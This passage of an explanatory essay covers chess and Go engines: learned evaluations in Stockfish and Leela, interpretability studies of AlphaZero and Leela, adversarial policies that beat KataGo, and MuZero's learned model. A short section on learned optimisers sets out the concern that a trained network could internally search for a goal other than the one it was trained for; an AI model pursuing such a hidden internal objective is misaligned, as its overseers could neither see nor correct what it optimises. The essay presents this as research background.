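Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, added inputs that represent threats and gained up to 46 points over its predecessor. Stockfish 19, the current version, came out on 5 September 2026 with a network design called SFNNv16. It drops redundant threat inputs, adds inputs for pairs of pawns and removes the second network. The developers measured a gain of up to 44 points over version 18.

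People still choose the network's inputs, and a chess player would recognise threats and pawn pairs as sensible choices. But people can no longer look up how much a threat is worth, because each input has 256 or more weights learned in training, and their effect on the score depends on everything else that passes through the later layers.

### Stockfish and Leela

Both of the leading open-source engines now use learned evaluations, but they are still very different programs:

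| | Stockfish | Leela Chess Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Alpha-beta | MCTS |
| Network's output | One score | Move probabilities and chances of a win, draw or loss |
| Positions per second (cp4space, 2021) | 50 million | 40 thousand |
| Usual hardware | Ordinary processors | Graphics processors |
| Source of training data | Engine scores, now from Leela | Self-play |

Leela's network also guides the search, as AlphaZero's does. Stockfish uses human-written rules to order and skip moves, and its network supplies only the scores that those rules use.

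Leela beat Stockfish in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2019, by 53.5 to 46.5, and again in early 2020, by 52.5 to 47.5. Stockfish won the next final by 53.5 to 46.5. It still used its handwritten evaluation then, so NNUE cannot explain why it regained the title. Stockfish has won every season since, up to the 29th in 2026. According to Stockfish 16's release notes, from June 2023, Leela was the challenger in most finals of the major tournaments. The margin between the two has varied a good deal. Stockfish won one 2023 final by 58 to 42 and the next by only 52 to 48.

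Like DeepMind's matches, these compare complete systems on different hardware. They are good evidence that a small network with a fast search can stay ahead of a large network with a slow one, but they do little to show that the AlphaZero method lost, given where Stockfish's training data comes from.

### An unreadable evaluation in the same job

*The 19th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC19*, a report on the season that began the day Stockfish adopted the network, called the prospect "a radical change to the architecture" of the championship's most successful program. Yet the engine's job stayed the same. The announcement of Stockfish 19 describes it as a "drop-in replacement" in the user's existing chess software, with stronger play and more accurate analysis.

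The free chess site Lichess used both kinds of evaluation for a while. In 2020 it introduced the version with the network for analysis that volunteers' computers run on request, and the classical version of Stockfish 12 for analysis on the user's own computer. Both gave players a score and a line of moves, so players had no reason to think of only one of them as a tool.

Karnofsky's definition of a tool depends on what a program does with its answer, and Stockfish still displays a move and a score and leaves the rest to the user. Readability may never have been why anyone called an engine a tool. Between 2020 and 2023, users could switch between the handwritten and neural evaluations with a setting called "Use NNUE". It would be strange to say that changing this setting turned Stockfish from a tool into an agent.

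Experts wrote the terms of Stockfish's earlier evaluation, but the developers relied on playing large numbers of games, rather than on reading the terms, to test and tune them. The project now does the same with networks. It has little alternative, because Sobczyk warns that training occasionally produces a network that plays much worse while every other indicator looks normal. Even before networks, reading the evaluation's weights was not enough to explain a move chosen after a search of millions of positions.

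People may instead have kept the label out of habit after part of the reason for it had gone. Stockfish kept its name, its interface and many of its users, so nothing prompted them to reconsider what kind of program it was. AlphaZero was new, and it prompted Kasparov's remark about machines as experts, which now fits Stockfish almost as well.

Some users missed the readable version. In *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023), a TalkChess discussion, a user called amchess argued that the classical evaluation's terms corresponded to the positional factors described by Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion. Amchess said that players could learn from the differences between the classical and neural evaluations, and knew grandmasters who found this very useful. Another user, syzygy, replied that removing the classical evaluation was understandable because it was a lot of code. Amchess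 considered Stockfish a worse teaching tool without it. That is a real loss, but explaining less does not make Stockfish an agent.

On Karnofsky's definition, the first reading is better. The second is more persuasive to anyone who found engines reassuring because people could inspect them. Test games are a good substitute for inspection in chess, where every game has a clear result and volunteers can play 60,000 of them to check one change. But they measure average strength and can miss a serious error in a rare kind of position. Stockfish also lost only one of the five reasons, readability. Its rules are still exact, its subject is still chess, its output is still advice, and its network does not change while it plays. Its unchanged reputation is therefore weak evidence about a program that lacks readability and one of the other four.

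## What the evaluation networks have been found to compute

Because a learned evaluation has no list of terms to read, researchers record the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, and test what information they contain. In AlphaZero's network, researchers have found many of the concepts that people once wrote into Stockfish. In Leela's, they have found information about moves several turns ahead, which classical engines obtain only by searching.

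### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

The usual test is called probing. A researcher chooses a concept that ordinary code can compute, such as whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen, and records the network's activations for many positions. The researcher then fits a formula, called a probe, to predict the concept from the activations, and checks it on new positions. The network stays unchanged. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one could compute the concept from the position on its own, and its success would reveal little about the network.

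In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used weighted sums as probes, with a penalty that kept most of the weights at zero. They probed for the terms of Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation and 116 other concepts, including pins, forks and details of pawn structure. They trained separate probes for each of the network's 20 main layers and for versions saved at different points in training. For comparison, they ran the probes on the raw board input and on an untrained network.

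The probes for numerical concepts were scored by r², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the concept. A probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. For Stockfish's total score, r² exceeded 0.75 halfway through the trained network. If Stockfish's scores had a standard deviation of two pawns, an r² of 0.75 would mean a typical error of about one pawn.

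Some concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard to predict from any layer. Others, such as Stockfish's measure of threats, were easiest to predict from an early layer and much harder to predict from later ones. The network may use such information in an intermediate step and then discard it, or store it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

Most of the concepts became predictable at about the same time, around step 32,000 of a million training steps. The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), also describes how the value estimate changed. Material and space began to predict it after 2,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility became important only at about 32,000. Fitting piece values to the network's estimates shows roughly how much each piece contributes on average, and by 128,000 steps the fitted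 values were close to those in chess textbooks.

Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, gave a similar account after studying games between the saved versions, before he saw the other results. He thought the version from step 16,000 had a crude understanding of material, and the version from step 32,000 beat it in all 100 games. After step 32,000, he thought the main progress was in king safety.

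Networks from separate training runs sometimes preferred different moves. In one well-known opening position, the networks from two runs gave about 90 percent probability to one standard reply, and those from two others gave nearly as much to a different one. Many players consider the two replies equally good. A description of one trained network may therefore be wrong in its details for another trained in the same way.

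Another basic weakness of probing, which McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, is that it finds correlations. A network may contain some other quantity that usually rises and falls with king safety, or it may contain king safety without using it. The probes' errors were still informative. Among the largest errors for Stockfish's score were 12 positions that the probe rated as better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula could ignore such captures because the program's search played them out. AlphaZero's network apparently includes some of their consequences in its evaluation.

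### Teaching grandmasters what the network had learned

A probe can find only concepts that somebody thought of testing. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find concepts that people did not already have. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with worse lines from the same tree. For each comparison they looked for a short list of weights, v, such that

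v · z(chosen line) ≥ v · z(worse line)

at every step, where z stands for the activations. Such a v represents something that the chosen line has more of, or, with the inequality reversed, something that it avoids.

The team discarded most of the candidate concepts. It kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and then choose the final version's move more often in new positions. Choosing a suitable earlier version to act as the student eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. The team then removed 27.1 percent of the remainder because they did not fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

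Four grandmasters, all with world championship titles, attempted puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

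Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts and got worse on two. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since no comparison group studied other positions. Schut and colleagues note that the players may simply have learned to look for counterintuitive moves.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to the natural square e3. AlphaZero first put it on g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. In the line AlphaZero calculated, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which leaves White better if Black's pawn has moved but lost if it hasn't.

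The team could explain this example, but they say it is unclear what it has in common with another puzzle for the same concept. The grandmasters may have learned to use something that nobody can yet put into words. That makes the network more useful for teaching, but its evaluation is still not readable in the way Stockfish's was.

### Future moves inside Leela's network

Newer versions of Leela's network are transformers, the type of network used in language models. A transformer keeps a separate set of activations for each part of its input, and components called attention heads move information between these sets. In Leela, each part is one square of the board, so researchers can examine what the network stores for a particular square.

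Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the move probabilities that Leela's network produces without search. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a smaller network did not. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the player's second. In their main example, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network receives only the position before the sacrifice, when the rook is not yet on h4.

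If the network looks ahead to the checkmate, information about it might be stored on h4. The team tested this by activation patching:

1. They ran the network on the puzzle and recorded the probability of the correct first move.
2. They made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered the network's choice but had little effect on the smaller network. They ran the network on this altered position too.
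3. They ran the original puzzle again, but at one layer they replaced the activations of a single square with those from the altered position.
4. They measured how far the probability of the correct first move fell.

Replacing the activations on the third move's square at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. Replacing the activations on the most sensitive of the squares with no special role reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, equivalent to a fall from 50 percent to about 37 percent.

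The team also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the third move to that of the first. Setting only the connection between those two squares to zero, out of the head's 4,096, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could identify the square of the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained network.

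The patching experiments are stronger evidence than probing alone because they changed the network's choice. But the evidence applies to difficult puzzles with one winning line, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth. The effect weakened with distance and varied greatly with the pattern of squares involved, and the seventh move seemed to be near the limit. In another set of 609 puzzles, each with two good continuations, disrupting the later move of one continuation often raised the probability of starting the other. This suggests that the network represents more than one line, but Cruz could not determine whether it was planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

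### Correct solutions that do not reach the output

Look-ahead inside the network does not always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) obtained a full set of move probabilities from each layer of the same network by switching off the layers after it. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the correct move the highest probability but the final output did not. The patching and probing results for these puzzles resembled those for solved ones, so the look-ahead appeared to be working.

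Most of the lost solutions involved sacrifices, which the final layers usually replaced with quieter moves. To test whether a general preference for safety caused this, the team altered the activations at layer 13 so that the network put less emphasis on countering the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 percent of the lost solutions.

The alteration is the closest these studies come to changing a weight in a handwritten evaluation, but it was less precise. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the alteration corrected the network's answers to 519 but caused the network to fail 129 that it had previously solved.

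A newer Leela network has a similar weakness. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's computation into thousands of components that tend to respond to recognisable patterns, such as the squares a bishop can reach. In one position, the network gave a queen move that checkmates immediately a probability of only 28.8 percent, and gave a pawn capture 35.8 percent. The researchers traced the error to components that overrated a defensive problem around White's g2 pawn. People can therefore sometimes find out why a learned network went wrong, but doing so takes a detailed investigation of a single position.

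### How much a network can do without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess without searching ahead. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest prediction, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

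Against people in fast games on Lichess, the program reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs on the same site, it reached only 2299. The team also ran a tournament between engines:

| | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy | 1777 | 2470 |
| AlphaZero, value | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela, policy | 2292 | 2858 |
| Leela, value | 2418 | 2858 |
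| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | 2299 | none |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | none | 2711 |

Whatever look-ahead the networks have learned does not replace search. The transformer finished about 400 points behind the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. For AlphaZero and Leela, a search of 400 simulations added at least 440 points compared with playing from either network output alone.

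The transformer also cannot detect when a move will repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw, because its input describes the current position but not the earlier ones. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a workaround.

### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues studied a network that carries information from one step of the game to the next. They found an internal representation of a plan that predicted the network's actions about 50 steps ahead and influenced what it did.

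The plan became longer and better during the first few steps. At the start of a level, the network sometimes moved the player around in circles, which gave it extra steps of computation before it committed to a push. Training encouraged this because the extra computation helped it solve more puzzles.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) then described the mechanism of planning in a Sokoban network. Bush and colleagues also studied planning in this game in 2025, and Sandmann and colleagues cite their work as evidence that such learned circuits affect a network's output. The Sokoban results make it less likely that the chess findings are peculiar to Leela, though both games strongly reward thinking ahead.

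### Learned optimisers

AI safety researchers have a particular reason to care about search inside a network. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, points out that training is a form of optimisation, because it searches for parameters that produce good results. The trained network usually doesn't search itself. An image classifier, for example, labels a picture without comparing possible outputs against a goal.

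However, training could produce a network that searches for outputs according to some internal criterion. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, and the training algorithm that produced it the base optimizer. The danger is that their criteria may differ, so the network might search for something other than what it was trained for.

AlphaZero's search already chooses moves by a learned criterion, the value estimate, but people wrote that search and can limit the number of simulations or inspect the tree. A mesa-optimizer would search within its own layers. Setting the number of simulations to zero would not stop that internal search, and the exact rules of chess would not constrain it, because Leela's program removes illegal moves only from the network's final output.

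The evidence from Leela partly supports this picture. The network represents future moves, these representations affect which move it chooses, and it seems to represent more than one continuation. Nobody has yet shown that it generates candidate lines, scores them and selects the best, which would distinguish a search from a large set of learned patterns.

The studies also don't establish what criterion an internal search would use to choose a move. If the policy does come from such a search, the search doesn't simply pick the move that leads to the position with the highest value estimate. In 97 percent of the lost solutions, Leela's value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move that its policy output ranked highest.

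A proven mesa-optimizer could still be a tool by Karnofsky's definition, because his tools also calculate which action would maximise some quantity. However, he assumed that programmers would know what that quantity was.

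## Positions that learned evaluation gets wrong

Lee Sedol lost the first three games of his match against AlphaGo in March 2016 and won the fourth. According to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016), AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game. Then Lee played his 78th move, which the professional commentator Michael Redmond called "really brilliant". AlphaGo answered with a mistake and resigned after move 180.

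Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a player choosing move 78 at 1 in 10,000. The figure presumably came from AlphaGo's policy network, which DeepMind had trained on human games. A prior this low makes the search much less likely to try a move. Under AlphaZero's selection rule, with c at 1.25 and 10,000 visits to the position, the exploration term for an unvisited move is 62.5 if its prior is 0.5, but only 0.0125 if its prior is 0.0001.

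AlphaGo's value network also overestimated AlphaGo's chances for eight moves, judging by tweets from DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, quoted by WGBH (2016). He wrote that the network's output was around 70 percent at move 79 and "dived on move 87".

### Why self-play leaves gaps

Training reduces a network's average error over the positions in its training games, so rare positions have little influence on what the network learns. Suppose that one kind of position makes up a millionth of the data, and that the network predicts a certain win (+1) where the player always loses (−1). The squared error is 4, the largest possible, but it adds only 0.000004 to the average. A tiny improvement on common positions can reduce the average by more than correcting this error would. Positions that never occur in training add nothing to the average, but the network still returns a value for them, with no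 indication that it is a guess.

Self-play rarely produces positions that arise from pointless-looking moves, because a strong program avoids those moves. The same network also plays both sides, so if it fails to find a way to capture a group of stones, the games will seldom expose the mistake.

Search corrects some of these errors. If the network's estimates at the ends of the lines are typically off by 0.3, and the errors are independent, the average of 100 estimates is typically off by only 0.03. But if the network rates a doomed group as safe, the same error affects every position in which the group is still on the board. If each estimate is +0.9 and the true value is −1, the average is +0.9 whether the search examines 100 positions or a million. The average changes only when the search follows a line as far as the capture, or close enough to it that the network no longer rates the group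 as safe.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, measured how far search protects a program against errors that someone has deliberately looked for. They took positions from recorded Go games and added one or two stones in places where they made no real difference. A strong program running 800 simulations checked that the additions left the player's chances about the same. The attack on a game succeeded if any position in it could be altered so that the program under test chose a move that cut its winning chances by at least 50 percentage points. The main target was KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learns by a method similar to AlphaZero's. In 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, the success rates were:

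| KataGo's simulations per move | One added stone | Up to two added stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

A very short search did not help, but 50 simulations made the attack considerably harder. The remaining mistakes were also less obvious. In a sample, amateur players could recognise all of the bad moves the network made without search, but only 70 percent of those it made with search.

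Lan and colleagues traced many of the errors to the network's heavy reliance on the most recent move. Averaging its predictions for two different orders of the same moves reduced the success rate of attacks that add one stone from 84 to 58 percent. These tests show that bad errors exist close to ordinary positions, but they don't show that anyone can exploit them, because an opponent in a real game cannot place KataGo's stones.

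### An opponent trained against KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found errors in KataGo that an opponent can reach by legal play. They trained an adversary program in games against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary's network started from random parameters and learned only from positions where it was the adversary's turn. When the adversary's search reached one of KataGo's turns, it used KataGo's own network to predict the reply. The team could run that network on any position but did not use its parameters. The adversary trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against later ones, and then against versions with more search.

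The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules for which KataGo was configured. In 250 sampled games, KataGo's value network put KataGo's chance of winning above 99.5 percent after its last move, but KataGo won only 1.2 percent of them. The adversary's network predicted the results almost perfectly. A neural network can therefore learn to evaluate these positions, which supports the team's conjecture that KataGo's network failed because its own games had been so different from these.

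Lan and colleagues objected that this adversary won only because the computer rules leave doomed stones on the board, whereas human players would normally remove them before counting. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary then lost every game. They then trained an adversary against this protected version, and it learned a different method that does not depend on how the game is scored.

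In Go, adjacent stones of the same colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary starts by placing a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones, and the adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo can usually save the ring with a simple move, such as capturing the small group inside it. Instead it plays elsewhere until the adversary can capture the whole ring and take enough of the board to win.

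In one game the team analysed, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances passed 90 percent before move 10. The adversary began to surround the ring at move 74, and KataGo could still have saved it just before move 189. The team's Go expert judged that a player with only a few months' experience might have found the saving move. In the adversary's wins, KataGo typically put its chances above 99 percent for most of the game, and this estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture.

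The adversary searched 600 positions per move. Against KataGo without the added rule on passing, it achieved these results:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The team estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary beat KataGo even though it is a poor player. A novice on the team beat it, and after more than 2,300 public games on a Go server it had a beginner's ranking. Its training took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

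The team also tested whether the ring itself caused the error. They broke the ring in one position by changing the colour of a single stone. This did not affect the best move or which stones were safe, and it altered the score by at most a point. Many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two positions very differently. The internal activations differed most clearly in a few parts of the network's 26th layer, although the error may originate earlier.

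Further tests fit the account of search given above. The Go expert chose ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it ranked a winning move first in eight. But adversaries trained against deeper search set longer traps. In a sample of games against KataGo at the lower setting, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after the last chance to avoid it, compared with 8.4 in games against KataGo with ten million visits. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits for each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move every time.

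The adversary also beat other Go programs without further training. It won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero, which is related to Leela Chess Zero, and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. The adversary was at a disadvantage because it predicted its opponents' moves with KataGo's network instead of their own.

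People had more success. The Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, studied the adversary's games and then used the method without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and beat it even after giving it the enormous advantage of nine extra stones at the start. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Others later used the method against several more programs. The programs therefore misjudge ring-shaped groups in general, not just after one exact sequence of moves.

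### Attempts to repair the evaluation

One remedy is to add the missing positions to the training data. In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started about 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions with such rings, and he later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo soon defended well against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 percent of its games against a May 2023 KataGo network at 4,096 visits.

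Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions and tested two other defences. One was to alternate between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. In each case, the team tested the defended program against an adversary trained to beat it:

| Defended program | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
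|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 network | 65% | 27% |
| Added positions, May 2024 network | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |

The May 2024 network did worse than the earlier one even though it had trained on more examples of the attack, which shows that the added examples had not taught KataGo to judge ring-shaped groups reliably. The two networks faced different adversaries, so the result does not show that the extra training was harmful. The adversaries changed the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it, which hardly matters to a human defender. Another adversary, which did not use rings, got the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91 percent of games at 512 visits but was less effective against deeper search.

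The nine rounds of training gave partial protection. The team separately trained an adversary using less than 5 percent of the computation spent on the defended program. This adversary won 81 percent of games when the defended program used 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096 visits. The training also made the program weaker in ordinary play, where it lost 66 percent of games to the original KataGo when both used 4,096 visits.

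Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program with a transformer instead of the convolutional network that KataGo used. A convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small overlapping areas, and Wu had suggested that it might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local test that fails on large rings. The team estimated that the transformer program reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits, but an adversary trained against it won 78 percent of games even at 65,536 visits. Convolution is therefore not the whole explanation. Self-play remains a likely cause, though the team could not rule out a more general weakness of neural networks.

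KataGo's developers have since added support for transformers, which they consider much stronger for the same amount of computation. The newest network in the published tests dates from May 2024, so those win rates may not apply to the versions in use in 2026. But Tseng and colleagues' transformer failed, which is a reason to doubt that a new architecture alone will solve the problem. In 2026, the leading professional Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour, apparently without using rings. His result reflects KataGo's ordinary strength and does not show whether the weakness remains.

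These attacks complicate the fifth reason for calling an engine a tool, that the program is fixed. An opponent can practise against a copy of a fixed program and then rely on it to repeat its mistakes. Tseng and colleagues propose, among other remedies, updating KataGo while adversaries are still learning to exploit it. That might make KataGo more robust, but its developers could no longer test the exact program that people would use.

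### Tests against perfect play

An adversary finds errors only in positions that its training happens to reach. In a solved game, researchers can check every move against a separate program that computes the result under perfect play. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained small versions of AlphaZero on two such games, Connect Four and Chomp.

Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares. A player chooses a square and removes it along with every square that is below it, to its right, or both. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. To find the perfect move, the solver gives every position a Grundy number, which is the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that none of the possible next positions has. For example, if the next positions have the numbers 0, 1 and 3, the current position gets 2. A player who faces a 0 loses against perfect play, so the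 right move from any other position is one that leaves the opponent with a 0.

On a square board there is a simple way to do this. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copies every move the opponent makes in the other arm. In sample games on 9-by-9 and 10-by-10 boards, AlphaZero played perfectly whenever it had a winning move. No such simple rule is known for rectangles in general, and there the results were much worse:

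| Game | Moves that matched the solver | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | 60.9% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | 47.4% | 0 of 60 |
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 0 of 60 |

On both rectangular boards, the first move was wrong in every game. Play usually became accurate only near the end, when few squares were left and the search could reach the final result.

The study also counted how often a position's result in self-play games differed from its result under perfect play. Training on such results would teach the network wrong values. In Connect Four, the solver rated 814 positions from these games as lost for the player to move, but that player won from 117 of them, or 14 percent, because the opponent also made a mistake.

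These figures probably exaggerate the weakness of the full method. Training used 7,000 games for each Chomp board and 14,000 for Connect Four, compared with 44 million for AlphaZero in chess. Kong and colleagues caution against generalising beyond the two games. Their Connect Four solver also ranks faster wins higher, so a slower winning move counts as an error even though the result is the same.

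The team then added the solver's best moves to the training targets, and the program now played all 60 games on the 10-by-11 Chomp board perfectly. But in a test on 35 positions reached by random moves, it chose a correct move in only 29. The team considers it plausible that this is because perfect games never reach many of those positions.

### Errors of handwritten evaluation

Evaluations written by people also make errors that search cannot correct. A well-known example in chess is the fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side cannot break. Suppose White has a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board, and Black has only a king. If the pawn would promote in a corner of the colour the bishop cannot reach, and Black's king is already there, White cannot drive it out and the game is a draw. An evaluation that only counts material gives this position a score of about +4. It gives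 the same score after almost any sequence of sensible moves, so minimax also returns +4.

A player can eventually claim a draw, after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, but that is usually too far ahead for the search to reach, just as the capture of the ring was in KataGo's games. An endgame table solves this case, but many fortresses have too many pieces for any table. A network trained on game results may even evaluate fortresses better than a handwritten formula, because if a type of fortress occurs often in its training games, the draws will pull the network's estimate towards 0.

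Handwritten and learned evaluations can both make the same error in every position of a search, but people discover and repair these errors differently. Anyone who reads a formula based on material can predict that it will misjudge fortresses, and a programmer can add a rule for a known type of fortress without changing the rest of the evaluation. Nobody predicted KataGo's trouble with rings of stones from its parameters, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited it before, although many players had used the program since 2019. Training on thousands of corrective games then failed to fix the error for small variations in the shape.

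A handwritten rule can also miss variations its author did not consider. Wang and colleagues attacked only programs with learned evaluations, so their results do not show that an equally thorough attack would find fewer such errors in a classical engine.

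## Search without the rules: MuZero

KataGo misjudged rings of stones, but its search always tracked the board correctly because exact code placed every stone and removed every captured one. Such code is easy to write for Go, but in a video game the player sees only a picture and a score, and for most problems outside games nobody has a complete set of rules.

In 2019 the most successful programs for video games were model-free, meaning they learned from experience how much each action tends to earn in a given situation, without predicting what would happen next. Several groups had trained networks to predict future screens and planned with the predictions, but their programs scored much lower. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) thought that such networks spent most of their capacity on details that might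 not matter. Their program, MuZero, keeps AlphaZero's tree search but replaces the rules inside it with a neural network that predicts only what the search needs.

### What replaced the rules

AlphaZero's search relies on the rules of the game to determine the next position, the legal moves and whether the game has ended. MuZero's search works with hidden states instead of positions. A hidden state is a list of numbers that the network uses to represent a real or imagined situation.

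| What the search needs | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| The result of a move | Exact code computes the next position | A learned dynamics model computes the next hidden state |
| The legal moves | Exact code rules out illegal moves everywhere in the tree | The environment rules them out in the current position only |
| The end of the game | The search stops and uses the true result | The search can continue and uses the network's value |

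Before each real move, the environment supplies the list of legal moves, and MuZero sets the probability of every other move to zero. Deeper in the tree it has no such list, so the search can try illegal moves. The network is trained to predict each move's share of the search visits in the current position, and that share is always zero for illegal moves. It therefore learns to give them probabilities close to zero, which makes the search very unlikely to try them.

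MuZero also cannot detect checkmate inside its tree, so it may keep adding moves after the game is over. To make this harmless, training treats the end of a game as a state that no action can change, and the network should then keep predicting the same value. But that value is still an estimate, and if the network gives a winning checkmate 0.96 instead of 1, the search uses 0.96 in its average.

### Three functions and one simulation

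MuZero's network consists of three functions, which the program trains together:

- representation: s⁰ = h(observations)
- dynamics: (r, s′) = g(s, a)
- prediction: (p, v) = f(s)

The representation function h turns what the program has observed so far into a hidden state, s⁰. In Go and shogi, it receives the last eight positions. In chess, it receives the last 100, because the program could not otherwise predict some draws correctly. In Atari 2600 games, it receives the last 32 screens, each reduced to 96 by 96 pixels, and the 32 actions that led to them.

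The dynamics function g takes the place of the rules. It takes a hidden state s and an action a, and computes a predicted reward r and a new hidden state s′. It always gives the same result for the same input, so this version of MuZero cannot represent a roll of the dice as several possible outcomes. The prediction function f gives move probabilities and a value, like AlphaZero's network, but its input is a hidden state instead of a board.

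Suppose that MuZero is playing a video game. It first runs h on the real observations to get s⁰, and f on s⁰ to get the first priors. A later simulation might then go as follows:

1. At s⁰, the selection rule picks action a¹. An earlier simulation has already tried it, so the tree holds the result: a reward of 0 and a hidden state, s¹.
2. At s¹, the rule picks a², which is new. The program runs g(s¹, a²) and gets a reward of 1 and another hidden state, s².
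3. The program runs f(s²), which gives priors for the next actions and a value of 3, and adds s² to the tree.
4. The program carries the rewards and the value back up the path.

The real game does not advance during the search. Each simulation runs g and f at most once, so it requires computation of the same order as a simulation in AlphaZero.

The last step, backup, differs from AlphaZero's because a video game can give rewards at any time. MuZero adds them up with a discount, which makes later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.9, the simulation's estimate for taking a¹ now is:

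0 + 0.9 · 1 + 0.81 · 3 = 3.33

The first reward counts in full and the second for 90 percent. The value, which stands for everything afterwards, counts for 0.9², or 81 percent. The estimate for taking a² at s¹ is 1 + 0.9 · 3 = 3.7. The preprint's formula for updating the averages, read literally, leaves out the reward for the action itself and would credit a¹ with 3.7 and a² with 3. This is presumably a slip, since it would give an action no credit for a point it scored at once.

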